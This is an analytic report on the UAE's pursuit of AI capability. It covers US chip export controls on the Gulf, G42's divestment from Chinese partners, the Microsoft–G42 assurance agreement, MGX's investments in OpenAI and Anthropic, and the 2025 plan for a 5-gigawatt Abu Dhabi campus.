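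The institute gives up income and secrecy in return. Anyone may use the models commercially without paying, and Artificial Analysis listed K2 Horizon's price at zero in October. Rivals can copy every method, which would be a serious loss for a company at the frontier but a much smaller one for an institute behind it. Publishing data sources also creates legal risk. The Jais paper disclosed that the team had translated 15 billion tokens from Books3, a collection of pirated books, which few commercial developers would reveal voluntarily.

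Even when a model of this kind is open, reproducing it takes a great deal of computing power, as the Dubai technology site tbreak points out. The institute's final runs cost roughly $20 million in total, which is small for Abu Dhabi but more than most universities can afford.

### The university's researchers

MBZUAI's research standing is high for such a young institution. CSRankings, which counts professors' papers at leading computer science conferences, has ranked it around tenth in the world in AI and related fields. The count divides credit for each paper among its authors and ignores citations, so a university can rise in the ranking by hiring many productive professors. Abu Dhabi could do this faster than it could build an academic tradition, and it recruited largely from abroad. The president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Two senior members of the Jais team also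 came from abroad, Timothy Baldwin from the University of Melbourne and Preslav Nakov from a research institute in Qatar.

Most students are foreigners too. The university has said that most of its graduates stay to work in the UAE, which would be a real gain for a country with so few citizens. But the K2 work is spread over three countries. Hector Liu, one of the two contacts for the K2 Horizon report, runs the laboratory in Silicon Valley. At the launch, Xing described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". The locations of the institute's offices suggest that the UAE had to do some of that work where the engineers already lived.

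The university is also training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, under an agreement with the government's human resources authority. This work fits the 2031 strategy, which emphasizes using AI, better than any of the models do.

### G42 turns to other companies' models

G42 was already adapting foreign models in 2024, when its Inception unit released versions of Meta's Llama 2 with extra Arabic training under the Jais name and built a Hindi model on Llama 3. As with Falcon-H1 Arabic, this took far less compute than training a model from scratch.

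In 2025, G42 gave data centres and investments priority over its own models. Its cloud business, Core42, sells access to models from OpenAI and others through a service called Compass, which also offers K2 Horizon. In early 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE that would use the local dialect and might have local limits on content.

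G42 remained partly involved in building models. Inception co-authored Jais 2, and G42 helped to launch K2 Think V2, but the K2 Horizon report lists only the university's institute as author. The division of labour makes commercial sense, because G42's customers want the best model available and no Emirati model was the best at any general task. A university does not have to sell its models, so it can justify one that is months behind if its researchers learn something from the release.

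## From Chinese to American partners, 2022–2024

TII trained Falcon on American processors, and G42 and its partners used them to train Jais. When those projects began, any Emirati institute with enough money could buy or rent such chips. Then the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and, a year later, extended the restriction to the Gulf. To get chips for large data centres at home, Emirati officials now had to persuade Washington that G42, which would build the centres, had broken with its Chinese partners.

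### How the chip rules reached the Gulf

In August 2022 US officials told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its fastest AI chips to China. They wanted to keep the chips from reaching the Chinese military, directly or through a third party, according to the Gulf business site AGBI. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, made the requirement a general rule.

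The rule measured a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, which TII used for Falcon, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992. The newer H100 scores about three times as much. But the controls targeted China, and buyers in Abu Dhabi could still order either chip.

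By the end of July 2023, officials had told Nvidia that some sales to the Middle East would need licences too. The company disclosed this in an August filing, quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*, but named neither the countries nor the reason. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) clarified both by extending the licence requirement, from 17 November, to countries from which officials thought chips might be passed on to China.

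American export law sorts countries into lettered groups. The UAE was in D:4, for countries that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology, and not in A:5 or A:6, whose members were exempt. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) listed 45 countries and territories that the rule covered, including the UAE, Yemen, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Kelley Drye, another law firm, used the UAE as its example in a briefing for exporters, *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*.

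BIS promised to presume approval for buyers in D:4 countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, but the UAE waited about a year for the first reported licences under the new rule. Gulf buyers had little commercial leverage to speed up the process. Nvidia's revenue was $13.5 billion in the quarter to July 2023, and all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan together accounted for 13.9% of it, or less than $1.9 billion. In November the company told investors that growth elsewhere would more than make up for lost sales to the restricted countries, as Fortune (2023) reported.

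### Why Washington worried about chips in Abu Dhabi

The simplest danger was that someone would buy chips in the Gulf and ship them on to China. An inspector can check for this by counting the chips. Remote access is much harder to detect, because the chips never move. A customer in Beijing can rent time on a machine in Abu Dhabi, train a model there and download the finished weights. TII had shown that remote training works when it trained Falcon-180B on machines it rented from Amazon.

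In 2023, BIS blocked part of this route by requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company wanted to install them. It feared that Chinese firms would train models in data centres abroad. But the rule did not stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that an Emirati company owned. BIS only asked the public what further rules might be needed for cloud providers and how a provider could recognise a customer who was training a powerful model. Until it settled those questions, protection against this depended largely on the data centre's owner, so G42's own connections mattered as much as its location.

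American officials also worried that model weights could be copied. A company that runs a leading American model in the Gulf has to store the weights there, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

### G42's ties to China

G42 had invested in Chinese technology companies and bought equipment from them. In 2022 it launched 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund with an office in Shanghai, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate*. Through the fund, G42 bought a stake worth more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, at a price that valued the company at $220 billion, as Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023) reported. G42 also held shares in xFusion, a server maker, and Honor, a phone brand. Huawei had sold both businesses after the United States restricted its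 access to American technology. Huawei had also supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres.

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply controlled goods to companies on this list, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often refuses. The 13 included Inception, which had helped to build Jais. Gallagher alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was connected to a network of companies that supported the Chinese military, and that G42 was still working with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI. He warned that hardware and software from Microsoft, Dell and other American partners could reach China through G42.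 He also wanted BIS to investigate whether G42 was using its ties to MBZUAI and Carnegie Mellon University to transfer technology illegally.

Gallagher's letter documents connections and describes risks, but it gives no specific case of G42 passing controlled technology to China. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later cited reports that US intelligence had caught G42 providing American technology that helped to improve Chinese missiles. If true, this would be much more serious than any shareholding, but the intelligence behind the reports is not public.

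Gallagher's other concern was DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company that G42 had reportedly absorbed in large part. CSIS scholars recount that in January 2025 Wired magazine described years of hacking and mass surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, with targets including journalists and human rights activists. The US State Department had fined former American employees of DarkMatter for breaking arms export law. Gallagher added that Xiao had held senior posts at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.

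This history raised a separate objection to sending chips to the UAE. Even if none of them helped China, the Emirati state could use them to watch its critics, and AI makes it much easier to search through calls, messages and camera footage.

### What G42 gave up

G42 had already agreed to change course by the time Gallagher wrote his letter. After talks with the Commerce Department in 2023, it made a secret deal with the Biden administration to move away from China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes on AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024). A senior G42 representative told the CSIS scholars that the company had "willingly" sold its holdings in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. In December Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." He also said G42 would stop buying Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported. In February 2024 the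 42XFund said it had sold all its investments in China. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

G42 also scrapped Chinese equipment from its data centres, including Huawei's. Its representatives valued the equipment at $1.7–2 billion, more than Microsoft later invested in the company. One of them admitted that much of it had already depreciated considerably, so the true cost was probably lower. Microsoft officials told the scholars that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines.

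Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted the licences approved. The UAE embassy in Washington helped arrange the CSIS scholars' visit in October 2024 and suggested people to meet, though the scholars could refuse its suggestions and also used their own contacts. The Emirati government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the delegation, but it did not fund the paper or have any say in its content before publication. The scholars toured one data centre and said they could not fully verify G42's wider claims. The best supported claim is that the hardware was removed, because Microsoft would have taken a serious legal risk by lying about it to Washington.

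### Reasons for doubt

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the 42XFund was still part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire. A new Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, had taken over its management. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also the parent of G42. Bloomberg's sources said the fund still held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. That is hard to reconcile with the fund's statement in February that it had sold all its investments in China. G42 referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, which did not reply, and Lunate declined to comment.

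The CSIS scholars concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganisation than a true sale. It matters mainly as a test of G42's good faith. Owning a small share of ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to chips in Abu Dhabi, so the transfer hardly changed the technical risk. But Washington was relying on G42's promises about things it could not easily check, such as who was renting the chips, and here G42 appears to have followed the wording of a promise more closely than its purpose. Bloomberg's sources did not know exactly what G42 had promised to do with the assets, so G42 may not have broken the deal.

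The scholars also pointed to a Lunate fund that tracks Chinese and Hong Kong shares, with Alibaba as its largest holding. This is weak evidence, as asset managers worldwide sell similar funds.

The state telecoms company e& continued to work with Huawei. In 2022 they launched a computing platform for 5G networks, months after e& had launched a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, the same month the 42XFund announced its sales, e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centres. e& then owned 40% of Khazna, which was building Microsoft's centres. Nobody has shown that Huawei had access to those centres, but e& was not following the policy that G42 had announced.

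China's reaction puzzled the scholars too. Beijing has often retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, but it did not complain publicly about G42, and they wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding. Chinese officials may simply have seen no benefit in drawing attention to Huawei's loss or in pushing a major trading partner closer to Washington.

### The Emirati reply

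Emirati officials did not claim to be breaking with China in general. One told the scholars that decoupling applied to "that isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology, and another called a complete break "anathema". China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023, and in July 2024 the two countries' air forces exercised together in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. On the officials' view, e&'s work with Huawei on telephone networks did not break any promise about AI. But the two areas are hard to separate because 5G networks and AI data centres increasingly share equipment and owners.

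The officials accepted the reasons for export controls but objected to how Washington applied them. One complained that the D:4 group put the UAE with "our crazy neighbors", although the country had cooperated with the United States on nuclear power since 2009 and was contributing to NASA's planned lunar space station. They also said that no one would tell them what a country had to do to move into a better group. G42 knew what Washington wanted from it, but the government had no comparable list, so it hesitated to impose the same break on other Emirati companies. This complaint is reasonable and may explain part of e&'s behaviour. A G42 executive added that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser rules.

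By 2026 the official position had fewer caveats. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba says in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Associated Press (2024) described G42 as overseen by the UAE's national security adviser. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to help sell Azure to governments and large companies.

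G42 did not need Microsoft's money, and its executives told the CSIS scholars that they had wanted only a partnership. Microsoft offered to invest after its leaders saw G42's plans for a large data centre in Kenya. It wanted a partner with money and connections in Africa and Asia so that it could sell cloud services there before Chinese companies did. The deal gave G42 the prospect of licensed chips and the backing of a company that Washington trusted. According to Fortune (2024), Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended American interest in such arrangements because they encouraged countries to stop working with Huawei.

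The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are Microsoft and G42, who drafted it in consultation with the two governments. Microsoft describes it as binding and says that both companies must meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of data centres
- export controls and the transfer of technology
- data protection and the responsible use of AI
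- "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the computing power and for what purpose

According to press reports that the CSIS scholars cite, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. The same reports describe strong encryption at the centres and audits by US defence contractors for weaknesses that China might exploit. The surveillance clause directly addresses the history of DarkMatter, but an outsider would find compliance very hard to verify, because governments rarely disclose whom they are watching and Microsoft has a commercial interest in keeping its host happy.

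G42 also told the scholars that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a catalogue by the US standards institute NIST, with closer checks on customers who train frontier models. The measures at the centre they visited seemed typical of a good commercial operator, but the scholars doubted that these were enough against a state. They cited an analysis by the research organisation RAND that found that securing model weights takes much stronger protection than AI companies or cloud providers anywhere were achieving. On that evidence, Emirati centres were about as safe as American ones against ordinary criminals, and both were probably vulnerable to Chinese intelligence.

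### Objections in Congress and the first licensed chips

In the partnership's first phase, Microsoft limited the technology it shared with G42. The second phase would bring restricted chips and model weights to the UAE, The Japan Times (2024) reported. On 10 July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, asked the White House to hold back the second phase. They first wanted a formal intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and military, and much stronger safeguards. They noted that the UAE's president had recently discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing.

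McCaul and Moolenaar also complained that the administration was moving quickly "without Congressional consultation or clearly defined regulations". Microsoft says that it consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed the text in response, and the chairmen mentioned productive conversations with the company. But their main objection still stood, because a private company had negotiated most of the conditions for exporting a strategic technology when no law or general rule set out what those conditions should be. Some Pentagon officials also doubted that G42 would ever break completely with China, Bloomberg reported.

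The Commerce Department reportedly approved the first H100 exports in late 2024, for a centre that Microsoft operated. According to Microsoft, licences from the Biden years let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, in a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. That is about five times the number of chips that trained Falcon-180B. If an H100 counts as roughly three A100s, it equals about 7,000 H100s, which need around 10 megawatts. G42 and Khazna were building three centres for Microsoft with a total of 160 megawatts, enough for perhaps 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. The licences of 2024 therefore covered less than a tenth of what Microsoft planned to install.

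### The bargain

The UAE made its concessions first, giving up much of its freedom to choose AI partners. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, accepted American audits and let Microsoft decide which governments could use the shared technology. In return, the United States allowed a modest number of chips into centres that an American company ran. Washington could still slow or stop the supply at any time, including by refusing the next application.

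Emirati officials accepted these terms mainly because they thought American technology was better, a view they repeatedly expressed to the CSIS scholars. Chinese models were improving quickly, but export controls prevented Chinese factories from making enough advanced chips to fill large data centres at home, let alone in the Gulf. Huawei still pursued business in the UAE. It was a top sponsor of Dubai's Gitex technology fair in October 2024, and a Microsoft representative said Huawei was using licensing delays to argue that Americans were unreliable. If Huawei could one day supply good chips in large numbers, the UAE would have much less reason to keep to the American terms.

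Microsoft executives argued that the UAE would by then find it too difficult to switch, because its software and data would depend on Azure. The scholars were sceptical, since Anthropic and other well-funded companies already run their models on several clouds. G42 was also trying to avoid depending on one supplier. It wanted software that would run on any brand of chip, and it bought chips from Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as using Nvidia's. This gave it some protection against Nvidia's prices and shortages, but none against US export controls, because all three companies need American licences to export their advanced chips to the UAE.

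The Emirati government still kept its own models as insurance. Faisal Al Bannai, whose council runs TII, said at Gitex that the country would use American technology while building AI platforms "that we control, we own". Emirati business people privately told the scholars that the Emirati models were not good enough for many uses and that their businesses worked with American ones.

G42 still did not have permission to import large numbers of chips for itself. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced worldwide limits on chip exports that favoured American cloud companies over local ones. Microsoft received further licences that September, but in November Brad Smith called this only a "first step" towards possible approval for G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

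## State money in foreign AI companies, 2024–2026

While G42 was dropping its Chinese holdings, Abu Dhabi set up a second company, MGX, to invest in AI around the world. By the end of 2026 MGX owned shares in the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Its paper profit on one of these stakes was about a thousand times what MBZUAI's institute had spent on the final training runs of its best models.

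### How MGX works

Abu Dhabi's leaders conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding partners, Mubadala and G42, kept their existing investments. MGX started with new money from Abu Dhabi's government, The Edge Malaysia reported when MGX launched in March 2024. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, Mubadala's head of direct investments, became its chief executive, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs the board.

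People familiar with the plan expected MGX to pass $100 billion in assets under management within a few years. Assets under management are the current value of everything a firm manages, including other people's money, and they grow when share prices rise, so the figure is not a budget.

MGX closed its first fund, Fund I, in July 2026 with $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, lists regional sovereign wealth funds and global pension funds among the investors and calls this the first time that the emirate had relied on outsiders in this way. The fund lets MGX make larger purchases than Abu Dhabi would pay for alone. It also limits MGX's use of the money for national purposes, because pension funds invest for a return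 and have no interest in whether the UAE leads in AI.

### What MGX has bought

The table lists MGX's largest AI deals. None of the headline sums is MGX's own contribution.

| Date | Deal | Headline sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Infrastructure fund with BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners and Microsoft | $100 billion | $30 billion from investors, the rest mainly loans |
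| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | The whole round, at a valuation of $157 billion |
| January 2025 | Stargate, data centres in the United States for OpenAI | $500 billion | All partners' plans for four years |
| October 2025 | Aligned Data Centers, an American company | About $40 billion | The value of the whole purchase |
| Early 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | $20 billion | The whole round |
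| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | The whole round, at a valuation of $380 billion |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | The whole round |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | The whole round, at a valuation of $965 billion |

These sums come to about $880 billion. MGX's own share is much smaller, though MGX has rarely disclosed it. In February, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing contributing hundreds of millions of dollars. The round grew to $30 billion, so MGX may have provided only 1–3% of it despite being one of its lead investors. MGX was not among the six leaders of Anthropic's next round in May, according to GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that was one of the six. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an anonymous online dossier, puts MGX's initial commitment to Stargate at about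 $7 billion, or 1.4% of the plan, but this is weak evidence.

MGX planned to spend about $10 billion a year on AI, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* (2026). At that rate, it would have spent about $20 billion in 2025 and 2026, or between 2% and 3% of the headline total.

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up announced, committed and paid money. An announced sum, like Stargate's $500 billion, is what the partners hope to spend, often including loans they have yet to arrange. Committed money, like the $49 billion in Fund I, is what investors have promised to hand over when the fund's manager asks for it. Only paid money has bought anything. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX and its partners have completed the purchase of Aligned and committed another $5 billion to expand it.

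The French campus is still mostly a plan. In 2025 MGX, Nvidia, the start-up Mistral and the French state investment bank Bpifrance announced a 1.4-gigawatt site near Paris, which they called the largest AI campus in Europe. A year later they proposed a second site and up to 3 gigawatts nationwide. Mistral will get priority access to the computing power.

MGX has invested in OpenAI more consistently than in any other company. The $122 billion round was its fifth follow-on investment, making six in less than two years, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). MGX has also bought into Databricks, whose software helps businesses build AI on their own data, and Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and designs drugs. Some of its other holdings have little to do with AI, including a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange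 Binance and a stake in TikTok's American business.

### Why nobody can add up the total

Outsiders cannot work out total Emirati AI spending from press releases. Adding up the announced deals counts some money twice, because the infrastructure partnership with BlackRock was one of the buyers of Aligned. Fund I mixes Emirati and foreign money, and MGX has not disclosed the proportions. The fund also holds a stake in the Emirati data centre company Khazna, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*, so money that looks like foreign investment may end up in Abu Dhabi, and money that looks like domestic investment may end up abroad.

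It is also hard to separate state money from private money. Sheikh Tahnoun's International Holding Company invested in SpaceX in 2022 (Fortune, 2026), long before SpaceX merged with xAI. That could reasonably count as a space investment or an AI investment, or be left out of state investment altogether because the company is not formally part of the government.

Official figures are also unclear. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, reported more than $100 billion of "AI-focused capital". Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, pointed out that the centre described the money as "deployed" in one part of its announcement and as "held" in another. Money that is held may not have been invested yet. About half of the total was MGX's Fund I, and the category also covered a reinsurance agreement for AI.

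The best published estimate is still the CSIS scholars' range, from early 2025, of many tens to possibly low hundreds of billions of dollars. They based it on interviews and announced funds, and did not set out a calculation. Later evidence suggests that the Emirati state has actually paid closer to the bottom of that range for AI abroad. MGX's spending plans point to about $20 billion in two years, and Abu Dhabi's shares in Aligned and older Mubadala investments would add to that. The total reaches the low hundreds of billions only if it includes commitments, borrowed money and partners' contributions. Data centres inside the UAE are a separate and growing cost.

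### What Anthropic's public offering was worth

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares closed at $97.17 that day, and an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX's unrealised gain was about $20 billion. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news report, adds that MGX was one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners.

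MGX's shares in Anthropic must have been worth at least as much as the $20 billion profit on them. The Associated Press put Anthropic's total value that day at roughly $1.75 trillion, so MGX owned at least 1.1% of the company. If MGX's average purchase price had matched the May valuation of $965 billion, a $20 billion profit would imply a stake of about $45 billion, or 2.5%. The true figure is probably between the two, since MGX also bought shares earlier at lower prices.

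MGX would have had to invest about $6 billion at February's valuation to make that profit, many times what Bloomberg had reported. Either it invested far more than was reported, or most of the gain came from shares it already owned. Shares bought earlier gained far more. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer investing without state involvement, bought $50 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and values them at $3 billion, sixty times what he paid, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

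The $20 billion gain is a paper profit equal to about $17,000 for each of the UAE's perhaps 1.2 million citizens, and some of it may belong to Fund I's outside investors. According to Fortune, the share price fell below $83 within a week of the offering and was about 45% above $83 by 4 December. Every $10 change in the share price moves the stake's value by roughly $2–5 billion. The gain does not bring the government closer to its AED 335 billion target, because national accounts do not treat a rise in share prices as output.

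### Votes, information and access

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires before a public offering, shows how little say a shareholder like MGX has. The company has several classes of shares:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares carry almost no voting rights and belong mainly to strategic business partners.
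- A single Class F share, which belongs to a company set up by seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.
- Class T shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the directors.

MGX probably holds Class A shares, since it is an institutional investor and not a business partner. A stake of 1–3% would give it roughly 1% of the general votes. Any four of the seven founders can together decide general votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), even if every other shareholder sides with MGX.

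Information is another possible benefit. Private companies often send large investors regular financial statements and sometimes let one observe board meetings, but those rights normally end when the company goes public. They also cover the business rather than the technology, so an investor can learn how fast Claude's revenue is growing without getting the model's weights or training methods.

In June 2026, about two weeks after MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion round, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic believed officials acted because they had learned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. It withdrew both models. Two weeks later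 the Commerce Department let it release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*. The order covered Emirati citizens along with all other foreigners, and MGX's shareholding gave them no exemption. Anthropic could not have granted one, because the US government had made the decision.

Informal influence is harder to rule out, because a company that expects to raise money again has reason to keep a rich investor happy. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May, the company published a policy paper warning against authoritarian governments' use of AI, with China as the main example, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. The omission is poor evidence that MGX influenced the paper, which was about competition with China and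 would probably have read the same without Emirati money. Anthropic also had dozens of other investors, and as a listed company it can now raise money from the public.

The UAE may have gained more in Washington than from the companies themselves. Investment in the United States became part of the 2025 chip agreement, and buying American shares and data centres was a way to show good faith. OpenAI became a partner in the planned Abu Dhabi campus after MGX had invested in the company. That investment may have helped, but OpenAI was short of computing power and had its own reasons to accept land, electricity and capital.

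### Is ownership a form of AI power?

Supporters of the strategy see the holdings as a way to turn oil wealth into technological influence. The UAE owns parts of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which gave it more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Their best argument is that if AI does most human work, as Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly expects, much of the world's income will go to the owners of the leading models and data centres. A small country could do very well from 1% of that income without training a competitive model itself. On this view, Falcon's decline matters little because Abu Dhabi owns part of the companies whose models replaced it.

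The opposing view is that MGX has built an investment portfolio while the capability stays abroad. The engineers, weights and most of the chips are in other countries, under other governments' laws. Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek both took part in Anthropic's May round, which GIC helped to lead, yet few people would call Singapore a leading AI power because of those shares. MGX's backing of three direct competitors also looks more like spreading risk than seeking control of any of them.

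The portfolio view fits the stakes in model developers better than it fits the data centres, because MGX and its partners bought all of Aligned and can decide where it builds and which customers it takes. But Aligned is an American company that needs American permits and power, and a French company is first in line to use the French campus.

Abu Dhabi could later use its investment returns to build AI capability. If MGX sold enough shares to realise its $20 billion gain, the money would buy about half a million advanced AI chips at $40,000 each, though Abu Dhabi would need American export licences to install them at home.

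## The 2025 agreement to build a 5-gigawatt campus

Microsoft had brought the equivalent of about 7,000 H100 chips to the UAE under Biden-era licences, and G42 wanted far more. According to the CSIS scholars, G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times the 160 megawatts planned under its agreement with Microsoft, or 1.6 to 16 gigawatts. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus.

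### The rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions by country. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy the chips more or less freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. The rule capped every other country's total computing power. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed lists the UAE in this group, with India, Israel and Poland.

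The cap was looser than it sounds, because companies could get chips without using it up. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) sets out the routes:

- Any buyer in a middle-group country could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Chips of the H100 class in that number need only about 2.4 megawatts.
- A company based in the middle group could apply to become an approved data-centre operator, with its own allowance of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.
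- A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a broader approval. It could then install up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25% in all of them together.

Chips that approved companies installed did not count against the national cap (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), so Microsoft could have put a very large number of chips in Abu Dhabi. G42 could have applied too, but it would have had to satisfy American officials about its ownership, suppliers and staff, and meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its sensitive data.

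BIS also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would normally refuse to license their export outside the group of allies. Every Emirati model had used less than a tenth of that compute, so this part of the rule mainly affected companies that planned to run the best American models in the Gulf.

Microsoft disliked the caps even though the rule favoured it over local firms. According to The National (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the caps would help China spread its own AI technology, as it had done with 5G telephone networks. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* made a similar argument and named the UAE among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more chips.

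The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that officials would not enforce the rule, would formalise the withdrawal later and would eventually write a replacement. G42 still needed a licence for every shipment under the 2023 requirement, but there was no longer a fixed limit on how much Washington could approve.

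### What the two governments announced

Sheikh Tahnoun had laid the groundwork for the agreement in Washington, where he met President Trump in the Oval Office on 18 March 2025. Three days later the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. The White House did not explain how the investments would reach that total, according to Reuters' *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* (2025). The only wholly new project it named seemed to be an aluminium smelter.

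The $1.4 trillion pledge is hard to take literally. It comes to $140 billion a year, more than a quarter of the UAE's annual GDP. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, a fortieth of the pledge. That count leaves out most of the shares and bonds that sovereign funds hold, and the funds can borrow or bring in partners, so the total is not impossible. It is probably best read as the sum of everything Emirati investors buy in America over the decade, including much they would have bought anyway.

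On 15 May, the day the January rule would have taken effect, Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus is part of a framework between the two governments called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a site of 10 square miles with 5 gigawatts of data centres, which G42 would build and operate with American companies. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the electricity. For scale, Barakah, the country's only nuclear power station, has a capacity of about 5.6 gigawatts.

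American officials stressed that nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the site. Being close to users shortens response times but hardly matters for training a model, which suggests that the officials expected the campus mainly to run finished models for customers in Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

The UAE made two main commitments in return, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It would "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It would also bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. The two governments also promised stricter checks on who rents the computing power.

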